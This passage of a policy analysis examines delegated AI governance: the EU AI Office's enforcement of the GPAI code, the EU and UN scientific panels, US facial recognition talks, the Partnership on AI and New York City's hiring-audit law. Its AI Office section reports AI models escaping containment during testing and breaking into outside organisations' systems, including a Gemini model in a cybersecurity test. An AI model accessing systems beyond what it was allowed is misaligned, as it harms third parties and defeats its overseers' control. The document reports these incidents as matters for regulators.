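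Some commitments also needed further explanation. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code requires companies to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The document compares this with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist. Commitment 8 also requires a "healthy risk culture", which officials will find it difficult to verify from paperwork.

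### The missing energy figures

In one case the code may have reduced what the regulator would learn. The Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*), but the code appears to exempt them in some circumstances when they lack the data. In July 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole and urged the Commission to fix it when it assessed the code (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission issued a favourable opinion three days later.

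Lagodinsky took the matter to the Ombudsman that October. His reading of the law looks strong, because a rule that allows estimates already accommodates companies that lack exact measurements. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had replied to him on procedural grounds, saying that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it.

If that is correct, the Commission had delegated the drafting in a way that left it unable to correct individual clauses. It could either accept the exemption or reject the whole code just before the deadline and write common rules itself, which it was allowed to do but was hardly ready for. The missing knowledge was also fairly ordinary. Estimating a model's energy use takes data on computing resources, electricity and hardware, and a developer should have most of this data or be able to get it from its data-centre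 supplier.

The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy. She closed it in October by encouraging the Commission to meet the AI Act's objectives for energy data, which is about the mildest outcome available (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Commission has separately paid for a study of how to measure AI's energy use in training and everyday operation. The study may lead to an energy label.

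### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The office sent its first formal requests in August 2026 to some developers of the most advanced models. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published a summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

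The code's final text made outside evaluation conditional. Within three weeks of gaining its powers, the AI Office was asking companies how much outside evaluation they allowed.

Accidents in testing soon became the main topic. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened in July, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The Commission's language became sharper. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

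By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) wrote in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing the Euronews report. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts contributed some of the questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

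Some lawyers dispute that the Act covers these accidents, saying its research exemption excludes testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product law, centred on when a product goes on the market, and that applying the office's powers to an unreleased model raises complex questions. The Commission replies that providers must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also lists evaluation before release among the new powers.

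The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model that escapes during a test can do as much damage as one on sale. But Gori's argument is about the wording, which a court may consider more important. The outcome could depend largely on whether some version of the models involved was already available in the EU, a question the Commission declined to discuss in September.

### Whether it can check the answers

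The formal steps the Commission has described so far are requests for information, which the companies answer from their own records. The office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's first documents insufficient, which is mildly encouraging because it means the office did not simply accept what it was given. But it would need much more skill to detect errors in a complete file than to notice that a file is incomplete.

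The office can in principle run its own tests to check claims about what a model can do, with support from its lead scientific adviser. Benifei thinks the office's legal powers are sufficient but says it still needs political backing, money and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that tests may come too late to be much use, because a provider can say it has already fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and moved to a different one.

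Testing a model does not reveal how often it broke out last spring, so the office needs logs or a witness to verify a count of past accidents. When a model attacks another company, the victim can be that witness, and the Commission found out about the RubyGems incident without a report from OpenAI. It is less clear how the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. According to an earlier Euractiv headline, however, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the post.

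Only employees can witness an escape that harms nobody outside the company. The AI Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, along with channels for public complaints and for firms that build on other companies' models. But Soder and Prović think the EU directive that the code cites probably doesn't protect staff outside the EU. Much of the staff at the leading American developers works in the United States, where they can use the tool but may lose their jobs for doing so.

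On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators. It would rate evaluators' skills and their independence from a provider's management, money and operations. The experts were broadly positive but had questions and concerns, including about how to score financial independence. The European Commission says that the office's views may still change. With a workable score, the office would know which evaluations it could rely on without repeating them, which would be a real help to such a small safety unit. The score would not lead to more evaluations, because companies would still have to commission them only when the code requires it.

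## Expert groups that advise governments

The chairs of the EU code wrote commitments that companies could sign. Most expert groups have less power. They only advise, which is the weakest form of delegation, and the government usually picks their members.

### The High-Level Expert Group on AI

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines. The EU then had no AI law to enforce, so the Commission had little need for facts from company records. It mainly needed agreement on what people should be allowed to do with AI, which is a question of values.

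The group's 52 members worked on the text for nine months, and the Commission presented it on 8 April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, counted only four ethicists in the group, himself included, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. The other 48 members came from politics, universities, civil society and, above all, industry. The count doesn't give industry's exact share, and it may make the group sound less qualified than it was, since a consumer advocate or a human rights lawyer can also judge which uses of AI are acceptable.

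Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, had to draft "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens. According to Metzinger, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry members and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the term "red lines" altogether. The published guidelines use the term "critical concerns".

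This is one participant's account, from the side that lost, but he made similar criticisms before the guidelines were published. In slides for an event at the European Parliament three weeks earlier, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". The mathematician Olle Häggström had helped to prepare text for the guidelines that the group did not use. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed with the charge of ethical white-washing, but he was an outsider, so his agreement is weak evidence about who removed what.

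Other participants were more ambivalent. The digital-rights group Access Now had a seat, and its analyst Daniel Leufer said it had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for regulation and red lines. But he added that Access Now was not "an anti-tech lobby", and *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that it takes money from technology companies. In *No red lines*, Metzinger himself told AlgorithmWatch that the guidelines were the best document on the subject anywhere.

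Companies knew which safeguards were practical, but that knowledge has little bearing on whether a state should score its citizens. A group that works by consensus tends to drop whatever a large faction dislikes, so the choice of members probably strongly influenced the answer to this question. Outsiders couldn't check the members' interests because the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

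### What reached the AI Act

The group's influence on the law is easier to trace than its critics might have expected in 2019. That June it recommended risk-based regulation of AI, as reported in Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*, and the AI Act is built that way. Recital 27, an explanatory passage of the Act, names the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements. Most of them have a binding counterpart, at least for high-risk systems:

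| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest provisions of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance (Article 10); other EU law covers most of privacy |
| Transparency | Instructions for users (Article 13); telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) |
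| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for bias (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Logs (Article 12) and quality management (Article 17) |

The overlap doesn't prove that the group caused these provisions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines that identified five core principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The Commission could have found much of the list elsewhere. The group's advice also didn't go straight into law. Two of its ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its White Paper of February 2020, an early step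 towards legislation. Recital 27 is decent evidence that the guidelines eventually mattered, but mainly as a source of vocabulary, since legislators and standards committees still had to work out what "robustness" would require.

The group had reduced the red line on social scoring to a concern, but politicians banned the practice in Article 5 of the Act. Autonomous weapons, also the subject of a red line, remain outside the Act because it exempts military systems. On social scoring, at least, the experts' compromise was a poor guide to what Europe's elected representatives would accept.

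### The EU's scientific panel

The Commission wrote much stricter rules for the scientific panel that now advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members also declare any interests that others might reasonably see as a conflict, including those of close relatives. The panel's secretariat publishes these declarations, the kind of disclosure the Commission had refused for the earlier group.

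Applications closed in September 2025. The European Commission appointed 60 experts, the maximum allowed, on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland.

The employment ban applies only during the term, so it did not exclude Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI. Their experience is arguably an advantage, because few people outside the leading developers know how those companies test their models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued more broadly, in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the Commission could not possibly manage every conflict. It also warned that companies would win court challenges to decisions if the panel was not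 objectively impartial. A published declaration can reveal a research grant, but not whether the grant affected anyone's judgment.

The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. It works like this:

1. Members must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for systemic risk.
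2. A majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert.
3. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its enforcement powers.
4. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert. An office that wanted to avoid a dispute with a provider could therefore let an awkward warning lapse without much explanation.

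Access to evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the vote. To get documents from a provider, the panel needs the support of a third of its members and the AI Office's agreement. Even then, only the rapporteur (the member leading the task) and the contributors, usually two, can see them. The other 57 or so members might have to vote on an alert based largely on what those three could tell them.

The Commission funds the panel, paying members for tasks that the AI Office requests and reimbursing their travel. The regulation provides no fee for work that members start themselves, so they have to prepare unprompted alerts in their spare time.

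The panel's only documented effect so far is that it contributed to the questions the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October 2026. The European Commission says the companies had to report every instance in which a model breached containment. Asking for every instance is better than asking about the incidents already in the news, because a company that leaves one out has given a false answer. But the Commission does not say which questions came from the panel, so the office might have asked the same thing without it. No alert from the panel has been reported, and no enforcement decision is yet known to have depended on its advice. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still defining its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control.

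### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has a 40-member panel that covers a wider subject and has no regulator to advise. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel must synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. Its reports must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe policy.

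More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years from February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The US called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and its delegate, quoted by the Inquirer, objected to the "nontransparent way" of choosing members. Ukraine abstained, citing a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

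Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution neither requires these disclosures to be published nor excludes people who work for AI companies. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company, and none of them could sit on the EU panel. Their biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* suggest that they work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

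The UN provides the panel's secretariat from existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions. The donors named so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from the technology sector. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel had not published the amounts or conditions of these contributions, or declarations of its members' interests. They say these omissions are not evidence of capture. They are not hostile to the idea of a panel, and Dignum served on the UN body that proposed it. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published in September, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies that it assessed.

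The United Nations' scientific panel on AI works fast. It released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began, and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce an assessment, partly because governments approve its summary line by line. The AI panel's findings need no UN approval, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Some of the speed comes from less checking. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

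The panel cannot demand documents and depends on what others publish. Tucker and colleagues found that its report warns against developers assessing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. This is a mild form of information capture, and it would persist even if no member had a conflict of interest. More transparency about members wouldn't fix it, but access to company records or more independent research might.

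Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also belongs to the EU one. At the UN Security Council in September, he called for licensing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The UN panel could not recommend that in its own reports. The hearing shows that the subject has attention, but no one has yet traced a government decision to the panel's work. Its first full report is due in 2027.

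### States with few specialists

A free and reasonably independent summary of the evidence ought to be more useful to a country with only a handful of AI specialists in its civil service, which probably can't commission its own review as Germany or Japan could. According to IPS (2026), the UN panel similarly argues that countries without scientific evidence to inform their policies will fall further behind.

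Eight of its 40 members are nationals of African countries. According to their UN biographies, four of the eight are professors in Europe or North America, at Princeton, ETH Zürich, Dalhousie and Luxembourg, and a fifth runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Only two are listed at African universities, Pretoria and Makerere. Nationality is therefore a poor sign of whether a member knows what a ministry in Ouagadougou has to decide this year, or how few people it has to do the work. Working outside African universities doesn't make these members less expert, and someone at Princeton may well understand the newest models better than a colleague with little computing power. The professor in Luxembourg also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso.

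When governments designed the panel, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says the bloc wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose form of administrative guidance by governments. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Their position protects the science, but it also gives the states that most need advice little say over what the advice covers. Tucker and colleagues say the July report focuses on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. A small state mostly buys AI products from abroad, so it may have more use for guidance on testing a welfare-fraud detection system in its own language than for advice about frontier AI. But an AI agent that attacks foreign networks can also hit a small state, which has almost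 no way besides the panel to find out how likely that is.

The resolution also gives individual governments no procedure for putting questions to the panel. The co-chairs hear governments' views at the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the report is discussed at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary donations. In July, Guterres promised proposals to help countries build capacity, according to the United Nations. No public evidence so far shows which governments use the panel's reports, or for what.

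In principle, the EU panel suits small states better. Every one of the 27 EU members, including Malta and Cyprus, has at least one national on it. A national authority investigating a product can ask for the panel's help, and if the AI Office agrees, the Commission assigns a rapporteur and two contributors. The office has to consider the panel's capacity and whether every country gets fair access. No such request is documented yet, which is unsurprising because the duties for high-risk systems were postponed and have not started.

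Small states elsewhere can also copy finished texts. Experts wrote the first drafts of the AI recommendations issued by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO. Governments then negotiated the final wording. A ministry can copy a principle more easily than it can interpret a review of the evidence. But the larger states shape these texts. Natorski reports that the chair of the OECD talks steered them towards a framework the United States would accept, and that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance.

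## Facial recognition talks and the Partnership on AI: why civil society groups left

Unlike an expert panel, which depends on a government to act on its advice, a voluntary body depends on companies to accept limits on their own business, often with no law requiring them to. In two cases, civil society participants left after deciding that taking part was no longer worth their time. Nine privacy advocates walked out of US government talks on facial recognition in June 2015, and the digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies had founded.

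### Why the Commerce Department held talks

In February 2012 the White House published a consumer privacy plan built on seven principles. The principles had no legal force, so the administration also asked Congress for a basic privacy law, according to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The White House told NTIA to bring companies, campaigners and others together to write codes of conduct for particular kinds of business (NTIA, *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Code of Conduct*, 2013). Facial recognition was the second subject of these talks, after mobile apps.

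NTIA had no power to write the rules itself. Its head, Lawrence Strickling, told the first meeting, "We are not regulators" (*Remarks of Lawrence E. Strickling*, 2014). Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could take action against those that adopted it and then broke it.

Congress never passed the law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) that the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law for companies. Kaminski (2016) argued in *When the Default Is No Penalty* that talks like these struggle to draw out industry's expertise when so little law backs them. Legal scholars call a rule a "penalty default" if it applies when negotiations fail and the better-informed side dislikes it enough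 to share what it knows and bargain. Companies at the NTIA talks faced no such rule in federal law, so they could carry on as before if the talks failed. Kaminski added that companies might even see the talks as the penalty, presumably because a code would give the FTC new promises to enforce.

### Sixteen months without a consent rule

The agency planned eight afternoon meetings between February and June 2014, after which the group might freeze its draft for outside review. Anyone could attend, watch the webcast or join by phone. The group eventually met 14 times and finished in June 2016, according to the meeting record in NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*.

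The early meetings gave participants plenty of information. FTC staff presented their own best practices, an official from the French data protection authority explained the European regulators' position, and a co-author of the US government's facial recognition tests spoke about software that estimates age. Participants then circulated use cases, definitions and a numbered list of issues, such as how long companies should keep face data. NTIA left the drafting to them and asked them to reach consensus, which did not have to be unanimous. CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reported that the code on mobile apps had gone ahead although two privacy groups declined to sign it. A single group therefore could not count on a veto.

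The talks broke down over a question of values. The advocates wanted companies, in general, to get people's permission before using facial recognition to identify them. In a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), they said industry participants could not agree on any concrete scenario in which a company should need permission. They could not get agreement even on an extreme case, in which a company that people have never heard of tracks them as they walk down a public street and identifies them by name. The advocates left the meeting of 11 June 2015 early, and the following week all nine who had taken part from the start withdrew.

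Industry had some reasonable arguments. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Facial Recognition Technology* (2015), records the view that people should not expect complete anonymity in public and that the technology's benefits make up for some loss of privacy. A shop also can't sensibly ask a suspected shoplifter for consent. But these are arguments for exceptions, and the advocates had asked for consent only "in many contexts". The position that no context requires consent is much harder to defend. Illinois and Texas already had laws requiring it, which covered about one American in eight, according to a researcher quoted by The Intercept (2015).

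Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, blamed trade associations. He told CIO that leading companies such as Microsoft and Google had already chosen to turn on facial recognition only for customers who asked for it. An association has no customers to lose, so it can take a harder line than its members. This is plausibly part of the explanation, but not all of it, because Bedoya also said that Facebook's and Microsoft's own representatives rejected the proposal, according to The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can’t save you from corporate eyes* (2015). A company can follow a practice for years and still not want to promise the FTC that it always will. Grant (2015) made this point for the Consumer Federation of America in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, saying companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their current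 or future business.

### What the remaining participants published

NTIA said it was disappointed and that the talks had made good progress. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an e-commerce trade group, was still optimistic and said participants, who had been meeting for 16 months, were getting to the point where they could "start putting pen to paper".

After three more meetings, those who remained agreed on NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* in June 2016. Almost every item in it begins by saying that companies "are encouraged" to do something. The law Illinois had passed in 2008, as GAO summarises it, covers much of the same ground:

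| Subject | 2016 recommendations | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before collecting face data | Companies consider whether enrolment is voluntary | Required |
| Notice | Encouraged | Required |
| Keeping data | Companies describe their own practice | Restricted |
| Sharing data | Companies encouraged to give people some control over sharing with outside parties | Restricted |
| If something goes wrong | Companies encouraged to offer a way to contact them | People can sue |

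The recommendations don't apply to security uses, such as detecting shoplifters, or to software that only counts visitors or estimates their age and gender. The drafting was careless in places. A footnote on anonymizing data tells companies to consider the type and use of "personal wellness data", a phrase that seems to have come from a document about something else.

The vague wording also undermined the plan for enforcement. In July 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, alleging, among other things, that it had implied to about 60 million users that they could turn facial recognition on, when it was already on by default. The FTC could act because Facebook had told users something specific. A company that adopts the 2016 recommendations and then does very little has hardly broken a promise, because the recommendations only encourage companies to act.

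The Consumer Federation of America said in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the recommendations were not worthy of being called best practices. The Consumer Technology Association, quoted in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, thought they balanced consumer protection with innovation. The critics have the stronger argument, because the NTIA text fell short of what other voluntary efforts recommended. Most of the voluntary guidelines that GAO found in 2015 already called for consent before a company identifies someone from an anonymous image.

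Nobody appears to have measured how many companies follow the recommendations. The Insights Association, a market-research trade body, welcomed them in *New NTIA Facial Recognition Best Practices Advance Research and Consumer Privacy*, which is unsurprising because they exempt counting shoppers. In 2020 GAO listed them alongside seven other voluntary frameworks without saying who used them. By contrast, it found that 29 of the 30 company privacy policies it reviewed contained information specific to a law, California's privacy act, which took effect in January 2020. But some industry representatives told GAO that state rules such as Illinois's had kept companies from testing or offering the technology in those states.

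### The Partnership on AI and Access Now

The Partnership on AI began in September 2016. VentureBeat (2020) lists its founding companies as Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights organisations. Membership figures do not show who pays the staff or who controls the board, which would be better guides to whether companies run it.

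When Access Now joined the Partnership on AI in 2019, it welcomed the chance to work with others in the field but wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and had to come with binding safeguards. It resigned about a year later. In its letter, Access Now said that civil society had an increasingly small role and that it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It added that members' views differed so radically that the Partnership's publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

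The complaint about influence is more serious for the Partnership than the disagreement over a ban. Even a well-run organisation would have had that disagreement, since Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition and were unlikely to join a consensus against it. One year was also a short time to judge the Partnership's effect on companies.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. She said companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their membership. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw, as well as work on fairness and transparency by companies she declined to name. VentureBeat reported that the Partnership also rarely disclosed which members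 had contributed to its policy papers. Outsiders therefore could not check her claim or Access Now's.

The Partnership published an explainer on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons said it decided case by case where it could have the most impact. It had already firmly opposed the algorithms that help courts decide whom to detain before trial. Perhaps a consensus body finds it easier to oppose products that its most powerful members don't sell, though two decisions are too few to establish a pattern. Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during mass protests. The timing suggests that public pressure influenced them more than their membership of the Partnership did.

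### The synthetic-media case studies

The Partnership's best-documented later work concerns synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. In 2023 the Partnership launched *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which drew on feedback from more than 100 organisations and individuals. It recommends that companies building the tools add hidden signals to their output, such as watermarks or records of a file's origin, that creators disclose synthetic content, and that platforms label what they confidently detect.

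Supporters of the framework agree to join a discussion group and contribute a case study every year. The Partnership does not audit or certify them, and compares the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws". The Partnership says eighteen organisations eventually signed up and each submitted a case study. That appears to be about one each over roughly two years, though the framework called for one a year and some supporters joined late.

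*From Principles to Practices* (Partnership on AI, 2024) analyses the first 11 cases, including one on how Adobe built disclosure into its image generator, Firefly. TikTok described new rules for labelling AI-made content, and the video company Synthesia described expanding its moderation to prevent misuse. In a later case, Truepic, which makes tools for authenticating images, reported working with Microsoft to document more than 500 attacks in Ukraine for use by prosecutors. These cases are more concrete than anything in the 2016 facial recognition document. But each organisation chose which case to report, and a company has little reason to choose one in which its labels failed.

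Google's case shows that this material can be useful but hard to judge. Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* reports that a simple label stating whether AI made or edited something can sometimes make it harder for users to decide what to trust. A regulator planning to require such labels would want to know that, and Google is well placed to study it. But Google also runs YouTube, and a rule that requires fewer labels would cost it less to follow. An outsider would need the underlying data to check whether that interest influenced the finding.

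In June 2025, after two years of case studies, the Partnership turned the cases into recommendations. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025), in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, advise companies to give context about where content came from and not just a yes-or-no label, which is close to Google's conclusion. They acknowledge that the cases are a limited sample. They also recommend regular compliance reports and internal audits, but for high-stakes uses they advise organisations only to "consider third-party verification".

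### What leaving changes

An NTIA spokeswoman thought the walkout would hurt the advocates' cause more than help it, according to Greenbook's *Our View on Facial Recognition Privacy Talks Breaking Down*, an account by a company that took part. The final text has no consent rule, which seems to support her view, but industry had refused that rule before the advocates left, so they probably lost little on that point by leaving.

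Leaving may have hurt the privacy groups more on smaller issues. In December 2014 participants were discussing draft texts on how long companies could keep face data and how people could withdraw from a database. Under the 2016 recommendations, companies only describe how long they keep data and, if they offer deletion, explain how to delete it. Advocates might have won firmer terms on these points, which threatened companies' business less than a general consent rule did. But after June 2015 none of the privacy groups that had followed the talks from the start was there to point out what industry's drafts left out.

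The walkout stopped the result from passing as a general agreement. Bedoya said that without consumer groups the process would be an "industry" one, not a multi-stakeholder one. On its own page, NTIA says only that "a group of stakeholders" reached consensus, and it links to critical statements from several of the groups that left. Four years later, GAO told Congress that NTIA had missed its original goal, partly because of the withdrawal. If the advocates had stayed and lost, companies could have cited the advocates' attendance at 14 meetings as a sign of support.

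Access Now's resignation from the Partnership had a smaller visible effect than the walkout from the NTIA talks. Access Now was one of more than a hundred members, and the Partnership later had over 120, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*. The privacy advocates who had followed the NTIA talks throughout all left together, so their absence was obvious.

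A group can also stay and press for laws elsewhere. The American Civil Liberties Union and EFF, which had both left the NTIA talks, were members of the Partnership in 2020 while they campaigned for bans on facial recognition in cities, states and Congress. Doing both makes sense if membership takes little time, but it makes less sense for a small group that has to choose. EFF had said the NTIA talks were no longer an effective use of its resources. Staying also lends the group's name to an organisation whose decisions it may not be able to influence.

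### Whether later laws used the knowledge

Lyons also defended the Partnership by saying that it made debates better informed even where it took no side. GAO's 2020 report offers some evidence for this. It used the Partnership's graphic to explain match thresholds, the settings that determine how similar two faces must be before software declares a match. A low threshold produces more false matches, and a high one misses more true ones. GAO also cited a Partnership representative on the need to tell users that they can adjust the setting. Technical knowledge from a voluntary body therefore reached the auditors who advise Congress, though Congress had not yet passed a law to which it could be applied.

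The defence works less well for the facial recognition talks. In 2017, a year after the NTIA recommendations omitted a consent rule, Washington State passed a law requiring companies to get consent before adding certain biometric data to a commercial database. Its legislators may have learned from the published presentations, but they did not take the consent rule from the final document. The Partnership's work on synthetic media is harder to link to legislation than the EU expert group's guidelines, which the AI Act names. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* notes that the organization has also compared documentation requirements across eight policy frameworks, which could save officials work regardless of who wrote the comparison.

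Information that companies volunteer can be enough if someone independent then tests it. The US standards agency, NIST, runs facial recognition tests that developers enter by choice. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using images that it does not share with them. It found that software for checking whether two photos show the same person produced false matches between 10 and more than 100 times as often for black women as for white men, depending on the algorithm. NIST officials told GAO that they would oppose making these tests compulsory, because that would change how they work and conflict with the agency's non-regulatory role. The Partnership's framework could allow similar tests. An outside tester could upload a few hundred AI-made videos to each platform that supports the framework and count how many get a label.

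## Private audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to hire an independent private auditor to check it for bias every year, and to publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

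New York City's law delegates audits to a market rather than setting up a full multi-stakeholder arrangement. The employer picks and pays the auditor, and no job applicant, union or rights group takes part in the audit. But the law is still a test of whether outsiders can make up for what a regulator doesn't know, because the city's consumer agency had little technical skill and left the measuring to auditors.

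### What the law covers

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies people for a job or promotion and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% is therefore exempt, but would be covered if it reversed the weights.

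The city consulted widely on this definition. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 comments the city received in the last round, in January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the city to delete "substantially assist", warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the phrase, and the city did. Few unions or other labour groups commented.

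Employers covered by the law must get the yearly audit, post a summary of it on their website and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the outcome. According to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023), the rules also bar anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or who has an employment relationship with the employer, from auditing it. Auditors need no licence, though some proposals for AI regulation would require one.

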